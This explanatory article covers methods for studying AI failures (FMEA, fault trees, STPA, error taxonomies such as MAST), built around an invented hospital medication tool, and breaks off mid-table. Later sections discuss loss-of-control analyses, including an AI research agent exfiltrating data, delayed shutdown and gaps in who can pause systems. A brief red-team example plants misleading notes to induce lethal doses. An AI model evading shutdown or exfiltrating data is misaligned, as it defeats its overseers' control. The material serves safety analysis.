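# Systematic Studies of How AI Systems Fail

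## What counts as a failure mode, a hazard and a performance envelope

A systematic failure study investigates how a system can go wrong, under what conditions, how often and with what consequences. Ordinary performance testing, by contrast, mainly measures how well a system does its task. Engineers have carried out failure studies on weapons, aircraft and spacecraft since the middle of the twentieth century. Researchers now do similar work on artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as programs that write text, recognise images or steer vehicles.

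The field relies on several words that everyday speech treats as near-synonyms, including failure, hazard and risk. A fictional example, with invented figures, helps to distinguish them. A hospital uses an AI tool to draft the medication list that each patient takes home, based on the patient's electronic record. A pharmacist checks the draft, and the patient's family doctor later prescribes from it.

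### Failures and failure modes

A failure is a single occasion on which a system does not do what it should, such as when the tool leaves a blood thinner off one patient's list. A failure mode is a distinct way of failing, which many failures can share. Leaving a drug off the list is one failure mode of the tool. Giving the wrong dose is another, and so is listing one drug twice under its brand name and its generic name.

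Engineers distinguish a failure mode from its mechanism, the underlying process that produces the failure. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide from a United States defence centre, gives the example of a transistor whose failure mode is an open circuit between two terminals, which an engineer can observe from outside, and whose mechanism is a crack in the chip. The guide also reports that 57% of observed failures in this type of transistor are excessive leakage, 34% are a low breakdown voltage and 9% are open circuits. An engineer can compile these figures without knowing the mechanism behind every mode.

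That is useful for AI systems, because an observer can rarely tell from a faulty text how the program produced it. *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines errors in natural language generation (NLG, the automatic production of text) by the output alone, counting instances of things that went wrong in the text. The paper also advises caution with words such as "hallucination", a common name for invented statements in a program's output, and even "omission", because both describe a process inside the system. It is safer to say that a drug the patient needs does not appear on the medication list.

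An observer also needs a standard to judge the output against. Van Miltenburg and colleagues name three: the data that the system received, an outside source of knowledge, and the purpose of the text. An output can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a patient takes a daily painkiller from the supermarket and nobody has entered it in the hospital record. A medication list without the painkiller would match the record but not what the patient takes. Two studies of the same tool could therefore accurately report different failure rates.

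### The origin of failure mode analysis

The term "failure mode" became common largely through failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list how each part of a system can fail and what would happen as a result. FMEA grew out of United States military reliability work in the 1940s and 1950s, although published accounts disagree about the year and the inventor. IEEE's reference page *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)* dates the first formal document, MIL-P-1629, to 1949. Barsalou (2024) also counts from 1949 in *75 Years of FMEAs*, and notes that some writers credit the Ford Motor Company with creating the method in 1977, when both Ford and Toyota were already using it. The Reliability Analysis Center credits NASA.

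The best-supported reading is that the military wrote the procedure down in 1949 and that NASA's contractors made it widely known in the 1960s, which would explain why NASA gets the credit. Two older documents raise slight doubt about the 1949 date. The 1980 military standard *MIL-STD-1629A* lists predecessors from 1974 and 1977 but none from 1949, though such a list need not go back to the beginning. Potts (1977), in *A Study of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, reported that the Air Force required an FMEA in every major procurement, yet he could find no military standard, manual or pamphlet that explained how to do one. His search was incomplete, however, because he missed the 1974 standard, which covered ships. Reliability engineering became a discipline between 1949 and the 1960s. Saleh and Marais (2006), in *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering*, credit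 a 1957 report known as AGREE with founding it.

### Hazards and losses

FMEA starts from parts that fail, but some accidents happen without a failed part. Safety engineers describe these accidents using the terms "hazard" and "loss". The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as any outcome unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system, such as an injury, a leak of private data or a failed mission. It defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions.

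Their example is a nuclear power plant, where a release of radioactive material is a hazard. Whether anyone dies also depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which the plant's engineers don't control. They do control the release, so they focus on preventing it. On this definition, a hazard can occur without any loss, as when the wind carries a toxic cloud out to sea. A hazard must also be a state that the designers want to prevent altogether. Being in flight is therefore not a hazard for an aircraft, even though it could crash, because aircraft are built to fly.

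For the medication tool, one hazard is that a patient goes home with a list that does not match the treatment they need. The loss would be a stroke, a bleed or a return to hospital. Many patients with a wrong list will come to no harm, perhaps because they still have their old medicine boxes or their family doctor notices the error.

Leveson and Thomas describe several accidents in which every component met its requirements. On some aircraft, software prevents the pilots from using the thrust reversers, which slow the plane after touchdown, until it detects signs that the plane is on the ground, such as weight on the wheels and wheel speed. One aircraft landed on a very wet runway and its wheels skimmed over the water. The software kept the reversers locked, as its designers had intended for a plane in the air, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. In another case, rental cars had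 an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled on a ferry in Washington state, the ferry's movement triggered the devices and disabled the cars.

A medication list can go wrong in the same way. In a constructed case, a patient with an irregular heartbeat takes a blood thinner to prevent strokes. The surgical team suspends the drug before an operation, as the hospital's protocol requires, and its status in the record changes from "active" to "on hold". The tool's specification calls for a list of all active drugs, so the tool correctly leaves the blood thinner out. The pharmacist checks the draft against the active drugs and finds that they match. The family doctor's software, as designed, cancels repeat prescriptions for any drug missing from the hospital's list. Nobody restarts the blood thinner, and three weeks later the patient has a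 stroke.

One could argue that the specification failed here. Leveson and Thomas would largely agree, since they attribute such accidents to flaws in the design of the whole system. The distinction matters in practice because it affects where investigators look. An engineer who checks the tool, the pharmacist's procedure and the doctor's software each against its own specification will find nothing to repair. A researcher who scores the tool against the record will mark this patient's list as correct. Investigators need a method that examines how the parts interact, such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the subject of the handbook, to find the problem.

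### Risk

A hazard is a state, and risk is a quantity. *Definitions and Terminology*, a reference chapter on safety terms, defines risk as the expected value of the severity of harm and traces the idea to a paper that the mathematician Abraham de Moivre published in 1711. If harm *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and severity *s*ᵢ, then

risk = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*s*ₙ

Suppose that, in every 1,000 lists, the tool leaves a vitamin off 20 and a blood thinner off 2. The hospital rates a missing vitamin at severity 1 and a stroke at severity 50. If every patient without the blood thinner had a stroke, the vitamin omissions would score 20 × 1 = 20 and the blood thinner omissions 2 × 50 = 100. If only one such patient in ten had a stroke, the blood thinner omissions would score 10 and the vitamin omissions would rank higher.

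The ranking depends on two judgements, the severity scores and the chance that a failure leads to its worst outcome. The Reliability Analysis Center defines severity by the worst possible consequence and counts the chance of that consequence as a separate factor in calculating how critical a failure mode is. It warns that the resulting numbers are subjective and should be used only as relative indicators. Most clinicians would reject a ranking that put a missing vitamin above a missing blood thinner, which would be a good reason to revisit the score of 50.

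### Performance envelopes

A performance envelope is the range of conditions in which a system's failure rate stays below a stated limit. It differs from an operational design domain, the automated-driving term for the conditions in which a developer declares a system is meant to work. Developers can declare a domain before testing, but they have to measure an envelope.

The medication tool shows why an overall score is a poor substitute for a performance envelope. The hospital checks 1,000 draft lists and finds that 95% are right. It then separates the patients by kidney function and finds that the tool tends to give the standard dose to people with kidney disease. These patients often need lower doses because the kidneys clear many drugs from the blood.

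| Patients | Lists checked | Wrong lists | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With kidney disease | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| Without kidney disease | 940 | 10 | 1.1% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The chance of a wrong list is about 1% for most patients and two in three for those with kidney disease, so almost no patient faces a 5% chance. The kidney disease group has only 60 patients, but chance alone cannot account for the gap, because a standard 95% confidence interval for their failure rate runs from about 54% to 77%. If the hospital sets its limit at 2%, only patients without kidney disease fall inside the performance envelope.

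The overall score also changes with the mix of patients. If *w* is the share of patients with kidney disease, the overall failure rate is 0.67*w* + 0.011(1 − *w*). At this hospital *w* is 0.06, which gives 5%. At a specialist clinic where half the patients have kidney disease, the same tool would get about 34% of its lists wrong, despite its 95% score at this hospital.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues argue that overall ratings of text-generating systems estimate average performance but leave worst-case performance and the types of error unknown. Their example is the E2E challenge, a competition in which systems with similar human ratings behaved very differently.

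Splitting the results only works if somebody has recorded the right condition. If the hospital had sorted its patients by age or ward, the kidney problem might have shown up faintly or not at all. The 10 remaining errors could also cluster in a group that nobody has thought to check.

### What makes a study systematic

For van Miltenburg and colleagues, an error analysis identifies errors, sorts them into categories and reports how common each category is. Reliability engineering adds a judgement of severity. Together the two traditions suggest five conditions for calling a failure study systematic:

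- A declared scope. The study states which system and version it covers, in what use, and what counts as a failure.
- A procedure for listing or sampling failures. Investigators either work through the system and list what could go wrong, or draw a sample of its outputs by a rule. Random sampling gives the least biased picture. Choosing difficult inputs finds more errors per hour of work.
- Categories that other people can apply. A usual check is to have several people sort the same errors independently and to measure how often they agree.
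- An exposure count, meaning the number of runs, users or miles in which a failure could have occurred. Dividing failures by exposure gives a rate.
- A judgement of severity, so that a missing vitamin and a missing blood thinner do not count the same.

Engineers who study a system before it is in use have no runs to count, which makes the exposure condition harder to meet. They can still meet it by stating how much use they expect, as reliability engineers do when they multiply a part's failure rate by its hours of operation. A study that omits this figure gives an orderly list of possible failures but not their rates.

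The table applies the five conditions to four familiar kinds of evidence about AI failures, in their typical form.

| Condition | Benchmark score | Red-team exercise | Viral chatbot error | Incident report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared scope | Yes | Usually | No | One event only |
| Listing or sampling procedure | Yes | If planned in advance | No | No |
| Categories others can apply | No | Sometimes | No | Sometimes |
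| Exposure count | Yes | Attempts, if logged | No | No |
| Severity judgement | No | Often | No | Yes |

Researchers who report a benchmark score, such as the tool's 95% on 1,000 lists, have already done much of the work of a systematic study. They have fixed the task, chosen the cases and counted them. They still need to sort the 50 wrong lists into categories and judge how serious each one is, which outsiders can also do if the researchers publish the outputs.

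A red-team exercise is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave. Testers might plant misleading notes in made-up patient records until the tool lists a lethal dose. If 12 of 300 logged attempts succeed, the attack success rate is 4%. That rate can't be used to estimate how often real patients receive a lethal dose, because the testers chose their inputs to cause trouble. A red-team exercise can meet all five conditions for its declared scope if it has a written plan, a full log, defined categories and severity ratings.

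Suppose a photograph of one medication list spreads online because the list gives a dose in milligrams instead of micrograms, a thousandfold error. The post meets none of the conditions, and even a million views would not be an exposure count. If the photograph is genuine, it shows that the failure mode exists, which the developer may not have known and which may be reason enough to start a proper study.

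An incident report on the patient who had the stroke would describe the harm and could trace how the suspended drug was left out of each later step. A count of wrong lists might never reveal that sequence. However, the incident report can't show how often lists are wrong. Five such reports from a hospital that has issued 200 lists mean that at least 2.5% were wrong, while five from a hospital that has issued 200,000 could mean 0.0025%, or much more if staff seldom report errors. A collection of incident reports can become a systematic study once the organisation running it sets a rule for what staff must report, sorts the reports into shared categories and records how many lists the tool has produced.

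## Methods for finding hazards before harm occurs

Investigators can count errors or collect incident reports only once people are using a system. To find hazards earlier, engineers work from the design, the written procedures and what staff know about how the work gets done. An FMEA starts from the parts of a system, a fault tree starts from one bad outcome, and an STPA starts from the decisions that people and software make. A team that applied all three to the hospital's medication tool would find different problems with each. The tool and its figures are again invented.

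### Failure mode and effects analysis

An FMEA team fills in a worksheet, one part of the system at a time. For each part the team writes down what the part is for, how it could fail, what might cause the failure, and what would follow for the neighbouring parts and for the patient. Many teams then score every failure mode from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity is how bad the consequence would be, and occurrence is how often the team expects the failure. Detection is how hard the failure would be to notice in time, so a high score is bad. The team multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number:

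risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A shortened worksheet for the medication tool could look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect on the patient | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | Leaves a drug off the list | Stops taking a drug they need | 8 | 4 | 6 | 192 |
| AI tool | Gives a dose in the wrong unit | Takes up to a thousand times too much | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
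| Pharmacist's screen | Shows only the first 20 drugs | Takes drugs that nobody checked | 6 | 2 | 8 | 96 |
| AI tool | Lists one drug under two names | Takes a double dose | 7 | 3 | 4 | 84 |

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is especially good at finding problems like a screen that shows a pharmacist only 20 drugs. If a patient takes 24, the pharmacist never sees the last four. Someone who started from harms such as strokes and overdoses would have little reason to think about the size of a screen, but an FMEA team examines it because the screen is on the parts list.

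The ranking is more doubtful because it comes from multiplying ordinal scores, which give the order of failures but not the distance between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 8, but nobody has established that it is a quarter worse. A dose in the wrong unit could kill the patient, yet it scores 100 against 192 for an omitted drug. That alone does not show that the ranking is wrong, since a graver failure can deserve a lower rank if it is rare enough. But if the hospital relabelled its top severity category 20 instead of 10, the wrong unit would score 20 × 2 × 5 = 200 and overtake the omitted drug, even though the order of the categories would not have changed.

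Occurrence scores can distort the result in the opposite direction. If a 4 means one list in 100 and a 2 means one list in 10,000, omissions are a hundred times as common as unit errors but get only twice the occurrence score. Very different failures can also get the same overall score. A trivial formatting fault with a severity of 2, an occurrence of 10 and a detection score of 5 would score 100, the same as the potentially fatal dose.

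In 2019 the American and German car industry associations published a joint FMEA handbook that drops the risk priority number. Teams instead look up their three ratings in a table that gives a high, medium or low priority for action and puts most weight on severity. This avoids multiplying the ratings, but the table still depends on a committee's judgement. Some engineers who have test data replace the occurrence and detection scores with measured failure rates and the share of failures that automatic checks catch. The hospital could measure detection by planting known errors in draft lists and counting how many the pharmacist finds.

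An FMEA team also considers each failure mode on its own. A wrong draft reaches the patient only if the tool makes an error and the pharmacist misses it, but no single row of the worksheet covers both failures.

### Fault tree analysis

Fault trees deal with such combinations. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1962 to study the launch control system of the Minuteman nuclear missile. The analyst picks one unwanted outcome, the top event, and works backwards through the events that could produce it, joining them with logic gates. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough. An AND gate means that all of them have to happen. A small tree for the medication tool has one gate of each kind:

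- Top event: a patient goes home with a wrong list (AND)
  - The draft contains an error (OR)
    - The draft is wrong and the patient has kidney disease: 4%
    - The draft is wrong and the patient does not have kidney disease: 1%
  - The pharmacist misses the error: 10%

The probability for an OR gate with two events, A and B, is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The 4% and 1% come from the hospital's earlier check of 1,000 drafts. No patient belongs to both groups, so the last term is zero, and 5% of drafts (4% + 1%) contain an error.

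For an AND gate, the probability is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Analysts often assume that events A and B are independent, which lets them multiply the probability of A by the probability of B instead of the probability of B given A. Suppose a hospital once tested its pharmacists with misspelt drug names and impossible doses, and they missed one error in ten. If 5% of patients' medication lists are wrong before a pharmacist checks them, then 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so 5 in every 1,000 patients go home with a wrong list.

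However, the tool makes a different kind of error. It writes fluent lists of real drugs at doses that would suit most patients, so its mistakes look like the correct entries around them. If pharmacists miss 40% of these errors, 20 in every 1,000 patients go home with a wrong list (0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02). The first estimate was four times too low because the hospital assumed that pharmacists were equally likely to miss an error whatever its source.

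Adding a second pharmacist reduces the share of wrong lists from 2% to 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.8% if the two pharmacists miss errors independently. If the second overlooks exactly what the first overlooked, the share stays at 2%. Engineers call a shared reason for several failures a common cause. An obvious candidate here is the hospital record, because both pharmacists compare the draft with it and neither can spot a supermarket painkiller that nobody entered.

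Fault trees are useful even without probabilities. Analysts look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the top event. This tree has two: a wrong draft for a patient with kidney disease plus a missed check, and a wrong draft for any other patient plus a missed check. Both include the missed check, so the hospital relies on one person to stop every kind of error. An FMEA worksheet would list the pharmacist's mistakes without showing that dependence.

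The analyst still has to think of every event in the tree. An analyst who stopped at "the pharmacist misses the error" would never reach the 20-line screen. Ordinary AND and OR gates also don't represent time. A special AND gate covers events that must happen in a fixed order, but an analyst would use it only after suspecting that the order mattered.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

In STPA, the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, the analyst treats safety as a control problem. The four-step analysis covers who or what gives instructions, what information they have at the time, and whether the instructions take effect.

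The analyst first states the losses and hazards. Here the loss is an injured patient, and the hazard is a list that does not match the patient's treatment. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that every list must match the patient's treatment when the patient leaves.

The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, the instructions they give (control actions) and the information they get back (feedback). In the hospital, the ward doctor sets the treatment in the record, the tool drafts a list from the record, the pharmacist approves the draft, and a nurse prints the approved list. Each controller acts on a process model, a picture of the situation that may be out of date. The pharmacist's process model is the record as it stood at the time of the check.

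The third step is to consider how each control action could be unsafe. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, a workshop run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Google, provide a sentence template for each of four possibilities. The pharmacist's approval fits all four:

| How the action is unsafe | The pharmacist's approval |
|---|---|
| Not given | The pharmacist approves no list before the patient leaves, so the patient goes home without one |
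| Given in the wrong situation | The pharmacist approves a list that lacks a drug the patient needs |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The pharmacist approves the list before the doctor's last change of treatment |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The approval stays valid after the treatment has changed |

The last step in STPA is to identify loss scenarios, which describe how each unsafe action could come about. Thomas and colleagues sort them into four classes: a controller has correct information but acts wrongly; its information is wrong, late or missing; a correct instruction fails to arrive; or a correct instruction arrives but has no effect.

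A pharmacist who approves a medication list too early may lack information that arrives later. In one scenario, the tool drafts a list at 9:00 with the usual dose of a heart drug, which is correct given the patient's latest kidney test. The pharmacist approves it at 9:30, ahead of a 10:00 deadline that the hospital set so patients wouldn't wait all day to go home. At 11:00 a new blood test shows that the patient's kidneys have weakened, and the ward doctor halves the dose in the record. At 14:00 the nurse prints the approved list, and the patient goes home with instructions to take twice the dose the doctor intended.

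No part failed in this scenario. The draft matched the record, the pharmacist approved a correct list on time, the doctor recorded the change at once, and the nurse printed the approved list. The pharmacist never learned of the change because nobody had designed a message to report it. The hospital could add such a message, or make an approval lapse whenever the record changes.

An FMEA team could easily miss this hazard, because approving a correct list is not a failure. An analyst could put it in a fault tree, but would have to think of it first. STPA analysts are more likely to find it, because they have to consider timing for every control action. But an STPA diagram that shows the pharmacist as a single box would probably leave out the 20-line screen. Hospitals that can afford only one of these methods will miss some hazards whichever they choose.

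### STPA at Google

Google's engineers first used STPA in 2020 and have since published several accounts of applying it to ordinary software. One of these, *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025), describes a system that copies road closures from an outside supplier to Google Maps. The supplier sends complete lists of closures, called snapshots. The system compares each new snapshot with the previous one and passes on only the differences.

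In their example, 25th Street first appears as closed in the second snapshot, but the instruction to close it never takes effect on the map. The third snapshot also lists the street as closed, so the system finds no difference between the two and does not send the instruction again. Drivers continue to see an open road. Klein and colleagues conclude that every component worked as designed. The lost instruction was arguably itself a failure, but an occasional lost message would have done little lasting harm if the system had compared the snapshot with the map instead of with the previous snapshot. Their revised control structure adds feedback on the closures that Google Maps actually shows.

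Google's engineers found this flaw before it caused an incident. The analysis took 26 hours of engineers' time and, according to Thomas and colleagues, revealed seven critical flaws in a design Google had already approved. They estimate that finding the flaws later, in testing or after launch, would have taken weeks or months.

A 2021 outage at Google shows how long a hazard can last before it causes a loss. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (2024) describes a program that reduces a service's quota of computing resources when the service appears to be using less than its share. The program received an incorrect usage figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. Google's system held the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it sent nobody a warning, and the reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage. Unlike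 the road closures, this case began with faulty data. Engineers could still have prevented the outage during the weeks of delay if they had known about the pending change.

Analyses often find missing feedback. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that most developers carefully design the path for instructions but spend less time, if any, on the path for feedback. In one real analysis, a control structure with only four boxes was enough to show that a controller lacked the information it needed to make decisions.

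The best-known result for STPA comes from a Google pilot study in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, identified defects whose earlier discovery would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) takes these figures from a 2021 Google publication by Falzone and Thomas. The result suggests that STPA can be worth the engineers' time, but it is weak evidence that STPA is better than the alternatives. The engineers judged in hindsight which incidents they would have prevented, and they worked for the company that later adopted the method. A fair comparison would need a similar pair of engineers to spend the same amount of time looking for defects with another method.

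In later accounts, Google reports that analyses taking weeks of engineers' time have uncovered hundreds of scenarios that could lead to an outage. These accounts also lack a comparison, so nobody can tell how many of the scenarios an ordinary design review would have found, or how many would ever have happened.

The method is also hard to spread. Google taught control structures in a two-day workshop, to which seven participants brought seven unrelated systems. The instructors struggled to learn enough about each system to give useful advice, and Holthaus found that the participants needed more time and expert guidance to choose the right level of detail. Google later offered a three-day course on the full method. About half the people who registered for the first course attended, and most of those who took the course did not go on to analyse their own systems.

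### Applications to AI developers

Mylius found that the published safety frameworks of some leading AI companies describe how the companies look for hazards. The frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic method, though the companies may use one without publishing it. Outside researchers have therefore tried the established methods on AI systems. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), whom Mylius cites, used case studies of narrow AI systems to show how STPA connects unsafe control actions with the scenarios that could lead to them.

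Mylius applies STPA to an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company. He takes the setting from an existing sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. He lists six possible losses and 18 hazards, then follows one hazard, the transfer of confidential data out of the company, through the remaining steps.

One control action is a decision by the company's safety team to shut the agent down. The team could fail to act in an emergency, shut the agent down when nothing was wrong, act too late, or keep it offline for too long. To explain a late shutdown, Mylius describes a team that notices a problem but faces pressure to finish important research. The team believes closer monitoring will be enough and lacks the authority to overrule the research managers. Testing the AI model alone could not reveal this hazard, because it lies in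 how the company makes decisions.

Mylius concludes that STPA identified causes that the safety case should address. This is a modest result, because the sketch he compared it with was not meant to be complete. He also accepts that other systematic methods might have produced similar findings. He recommends that AI companies have one or two people try STPA on a single threat, compare their findings with those from current methods, and record the cost. Such a trial would provide the comparison that Google's figures lack.

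Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examine whole organisations. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably check, reverse or stop the changes an AI system makes inside a company in time to prevent serious harm. They study a generic AI developer, which they reconstruct from companies' safety frameworks, risk reports and other public documents. In part of their work, they use System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method related to STPA for systems that exist only as a description. They list who is supposed to control what, note every missing or inconsistent element, then search other evidence to see whether the company meets each requirement.

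The resulting model has 21 rows, and it yielded about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents describe technical safeguards such as access controls in some detail, but they are much thinner on who is responsible for what. They name nobody to carry out four tasks:

- keeping the access policy up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and preparing quarterly summaries
- pausing or restricting a system
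- reporting incidents

A 2025 California law requires developers to produce the assessments and summaries, so outsiders might expect to be able to check them. Carlucci and colleagues found a named role with the power to widen an AI system's use before an audit, but none with the power to narrow it.

The 50 items are gaps in what companies have published. A company may well have someone in charge of pausing its systems without saying so, and Carlucci and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Their finding still matters to regulators and auditors, who cannot confirm from the public record that anyone has that responsibility.

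One hazard in the STPA part of the study closely resembles the hospital's timing problem. The safety team orders an AI system to stop only after it has produced something harmful. The team may have recognised the danger and followed the company's procedure, but the procedure was too slow. Checking that the stop command works would not reveal this problem, so the company would also need to compare how long it takes to decide with how quickly harm can occur.

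Carlucci and colleagues also use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to study how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. In their model, one group sets the coding standards, the limits on the AI agent, the rules for human review and the thresholds for alerts. If that group is under pressure to speed up work, it may relax all of them a little over several months. Each change could be reasonable by itself, but together they weaken several safeguards, so pressure on a single group acts as a common cause. An analyst who multiplied the failure rates of those safeguards as if they were independent would overestimate the protection they provide.

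FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how people are supposed to work. Their account of gradual relaxation is therefore a hypothesis for companies to check against their own data. They also discarded two other patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. Reporting the discarded patterns makes the study easier to trust because it shows that the method doesn't find a hazard everywhere.

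### Differences between analysts

All these methods depend on judgement. An FMEA team chooses its scores, a fault tree analyst chooses the events, and an STPA analyst chooses the system's boundaries and the level of detail. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts working from the same documents would produce different control structures and different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which are meant to record the judgements so that others can examine them.

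A reader can follow every step of a written analysis and still not know whether a second team would have found the same hazards. To check this, several teams could analyse one system independently and compare their lists, much as researchers measure agreement when several people sort the same errors. If two teams at a hospital each found ten hazards and nine were the same, the hospital could be fairly confident in the result. If only two were the same, it should assume that many others remain, and it might do better to combine the lists than to argue over which is correct.

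Using AI in the analysis adds another source of variation. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest loss scenarios and sort them into groups, and they warn that this can skew which scenarios an analyst considers. Mylius is more hopeful about using AI because STPA breaks the work into small steps that people can check. Both could be right, since a language model may help a team list more scenarios without making the list more complete.

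### Putting probabilities on AI risks

STPA does not produce failure rates. The hospital's analysts could identify the outdated list without knowing whether it affects one patient a year or one a day. To find out, they would need to count how often doctors change a treatment between the pharmacist's approval and the patient's departure. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their hazards because the necessary data on frequency and consequences are not public.

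Probabilistic risk assessment is the established way to estimate the probability of accidents. Analysts combine fault trees with event trees, which trace an initial fault forwards to its possible consequences, and attach a probability to each branch. US nuclear regulators have used it since the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. NASA was slower to accept it. An early calculation for the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low chance of a successful Moon mission, which discouraged the agency from further work of this kind until after the *Challenger* accident in 1986. In the meantime, it relied on failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and other methods without probabilities.

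The research organisation SaferAI has built similar models of how criminals might use AI in cyberattacks. Analysts divide an attack into steps, estimate the probability of each, and combine the estimates. Carlucci and colleagues think this approach suits cyberattacks because security experts already have a standard list of attack steps and decades of records. They argue that it does not work for loss of control, because there is no agreed way to divide such an event into steps, no catastrophic case had occurred when they wrote in June 2026, and tests of how AI systems are inclined to behave remain immature. One of the four, Jakub Kryś, works at SaferAI and helped build the cyber models, so these doubts come partly from someone who uses quantitative methods himself.

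Errors in estimating the chance of each step in a disaster can multiply into a much larger error in the overall estimate. In an invented example, a disaster requires five steps, and an expert gives each a 10% chance once the previous step has happened. Multiplying these gives 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the true chance of every step were three times higher, the result would be 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400, and if it were three times lower, about 1 in 24 million. Some errors may cancel out when the estimates come from separate sources, but this is less likely when a single expert who is too optimistic or too pessimistic supplies all five.

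Mylius argues that expert judgement without probabilities may be the best available method where data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. This is a good argument against giving a final figure such as 1 in 100,000, which looks far more precise than it is. It is a weaker argument against writing out the steps behind the figure, because doing so helps analysts see which estimate affects the answer most and whether anyone could measure it. In the hospital's fault tree, that estimate is the pharmacist's miss rate, which the hospital could measure in a few weeks by planting fluently written errors in a sample of drafts.

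## Catalogues of failures built from recorded runs

Once an AI system is in use, researchers can study its failures from records instead of predicting them. Many recent systems are agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a database. Developers can record each run as a trace, which contains the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. Researchers who read enough traces can sort the failures into a taxonomy, a defined set of categories that other people can apply to the same cases.

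### How researchers build a taxonomy

Suppose the hospital replaces its medication tool with an agent that opens the patient's record, looks up each drug and then writes the list. Researchers who wanted a taxonomy of the agent's failures would usually work in six steps:

1. They draw a sample of traces, either from all runs or only from those that ended in a wrong list.
2. They read each trace and describe in their own words what went wrong. One note might read "kidney test did not load, agent carried on", another "used last year's blood test", and another "looked up the same drug nine times".
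3. They merge notes that describe the same problem and separate notes that only look alike. The two notes about test results might become "proceeds without current information".
4. They write a definition for each category, with examples and a rule for borderline cases.
5. Several people label the same traces without seeing each other's answers, and the researchers measure how often they agree.
6. The researchers discuss the disagreements, rewrite the definitions and test them again on other traces. When agreement is good enough, they fix the definitions and label the remaining traces.

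Researchers describe failures freely early on because those who start from a fixed list tend to find only what is on it. Merging the notes takes the most judgement. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, merged labels that referred to the same mechanism, and split failures that looked similar but differed in cause, warning signs or remedy. Each time they changed a category, they relabelled the earlier cases.

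### Cohen's kappa

Two people who label at random will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the two people agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Suppose two pharmacists read 100 traces and mark those in which the agent repeats a step. Each marks 50 traces, and they agree on 80 of the 100. By chance, both would mark a trace in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and both would leave it unmarked in another 25%, so *p*ₑ is 50%. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

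The correction matters most for rare failures. Suppose each pharmacist marks only 10 of the 100 traces, and they have none in common. They still agree on the 80 traces that neither marked. Chance agreement is now 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, and kappa falls to −0.11.

By a widely used convention, agreement scores from 0.61 to 0.80 count as substantial and higher scores as almost perfect. Li and colleagues got only 0.3 to 0.4 in their pilot, largely because their annotators interpreted borderline cases differently. After they rewrote the rules, a second person labeled cases without seeing the earlier labels. Agreement between the two sets of labels on the type of failure was 0.65 for one set of cases and 0.72 for another.

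A high kappa shows that people apply the definitions consistently, but the definitions could still be wrong. If the hospital taught both pharmacists to count every unusual dose as an error, they could agree perfectly and still mislabel many doses that doctors had good reasons to prescribe.

### MAST

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) presented the best-known catalogue of agent failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They studied seven systems in which several agents, each with its own role, work on a task by exchanging messages: ChatDev, MetaGPT, HyperAgent, AppWorld, AG2, Magentic-One and OpenManus. ChatDev, for example, imitates a software company, with agents acting as chief executive, programmer and tester.

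Six expert annotators helped develop the taxonomy, which has 14 failure modes in three groups. The final dataset contains 1,642 traces. The table gives each mode's share of the failures found in them.

| Group | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeys the task's instructions | 11.8% |
| | Disobeys its assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Repeats steps already completed | 15.7% |
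| | Loses the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Does not ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Does not pass on information | Under 1% |
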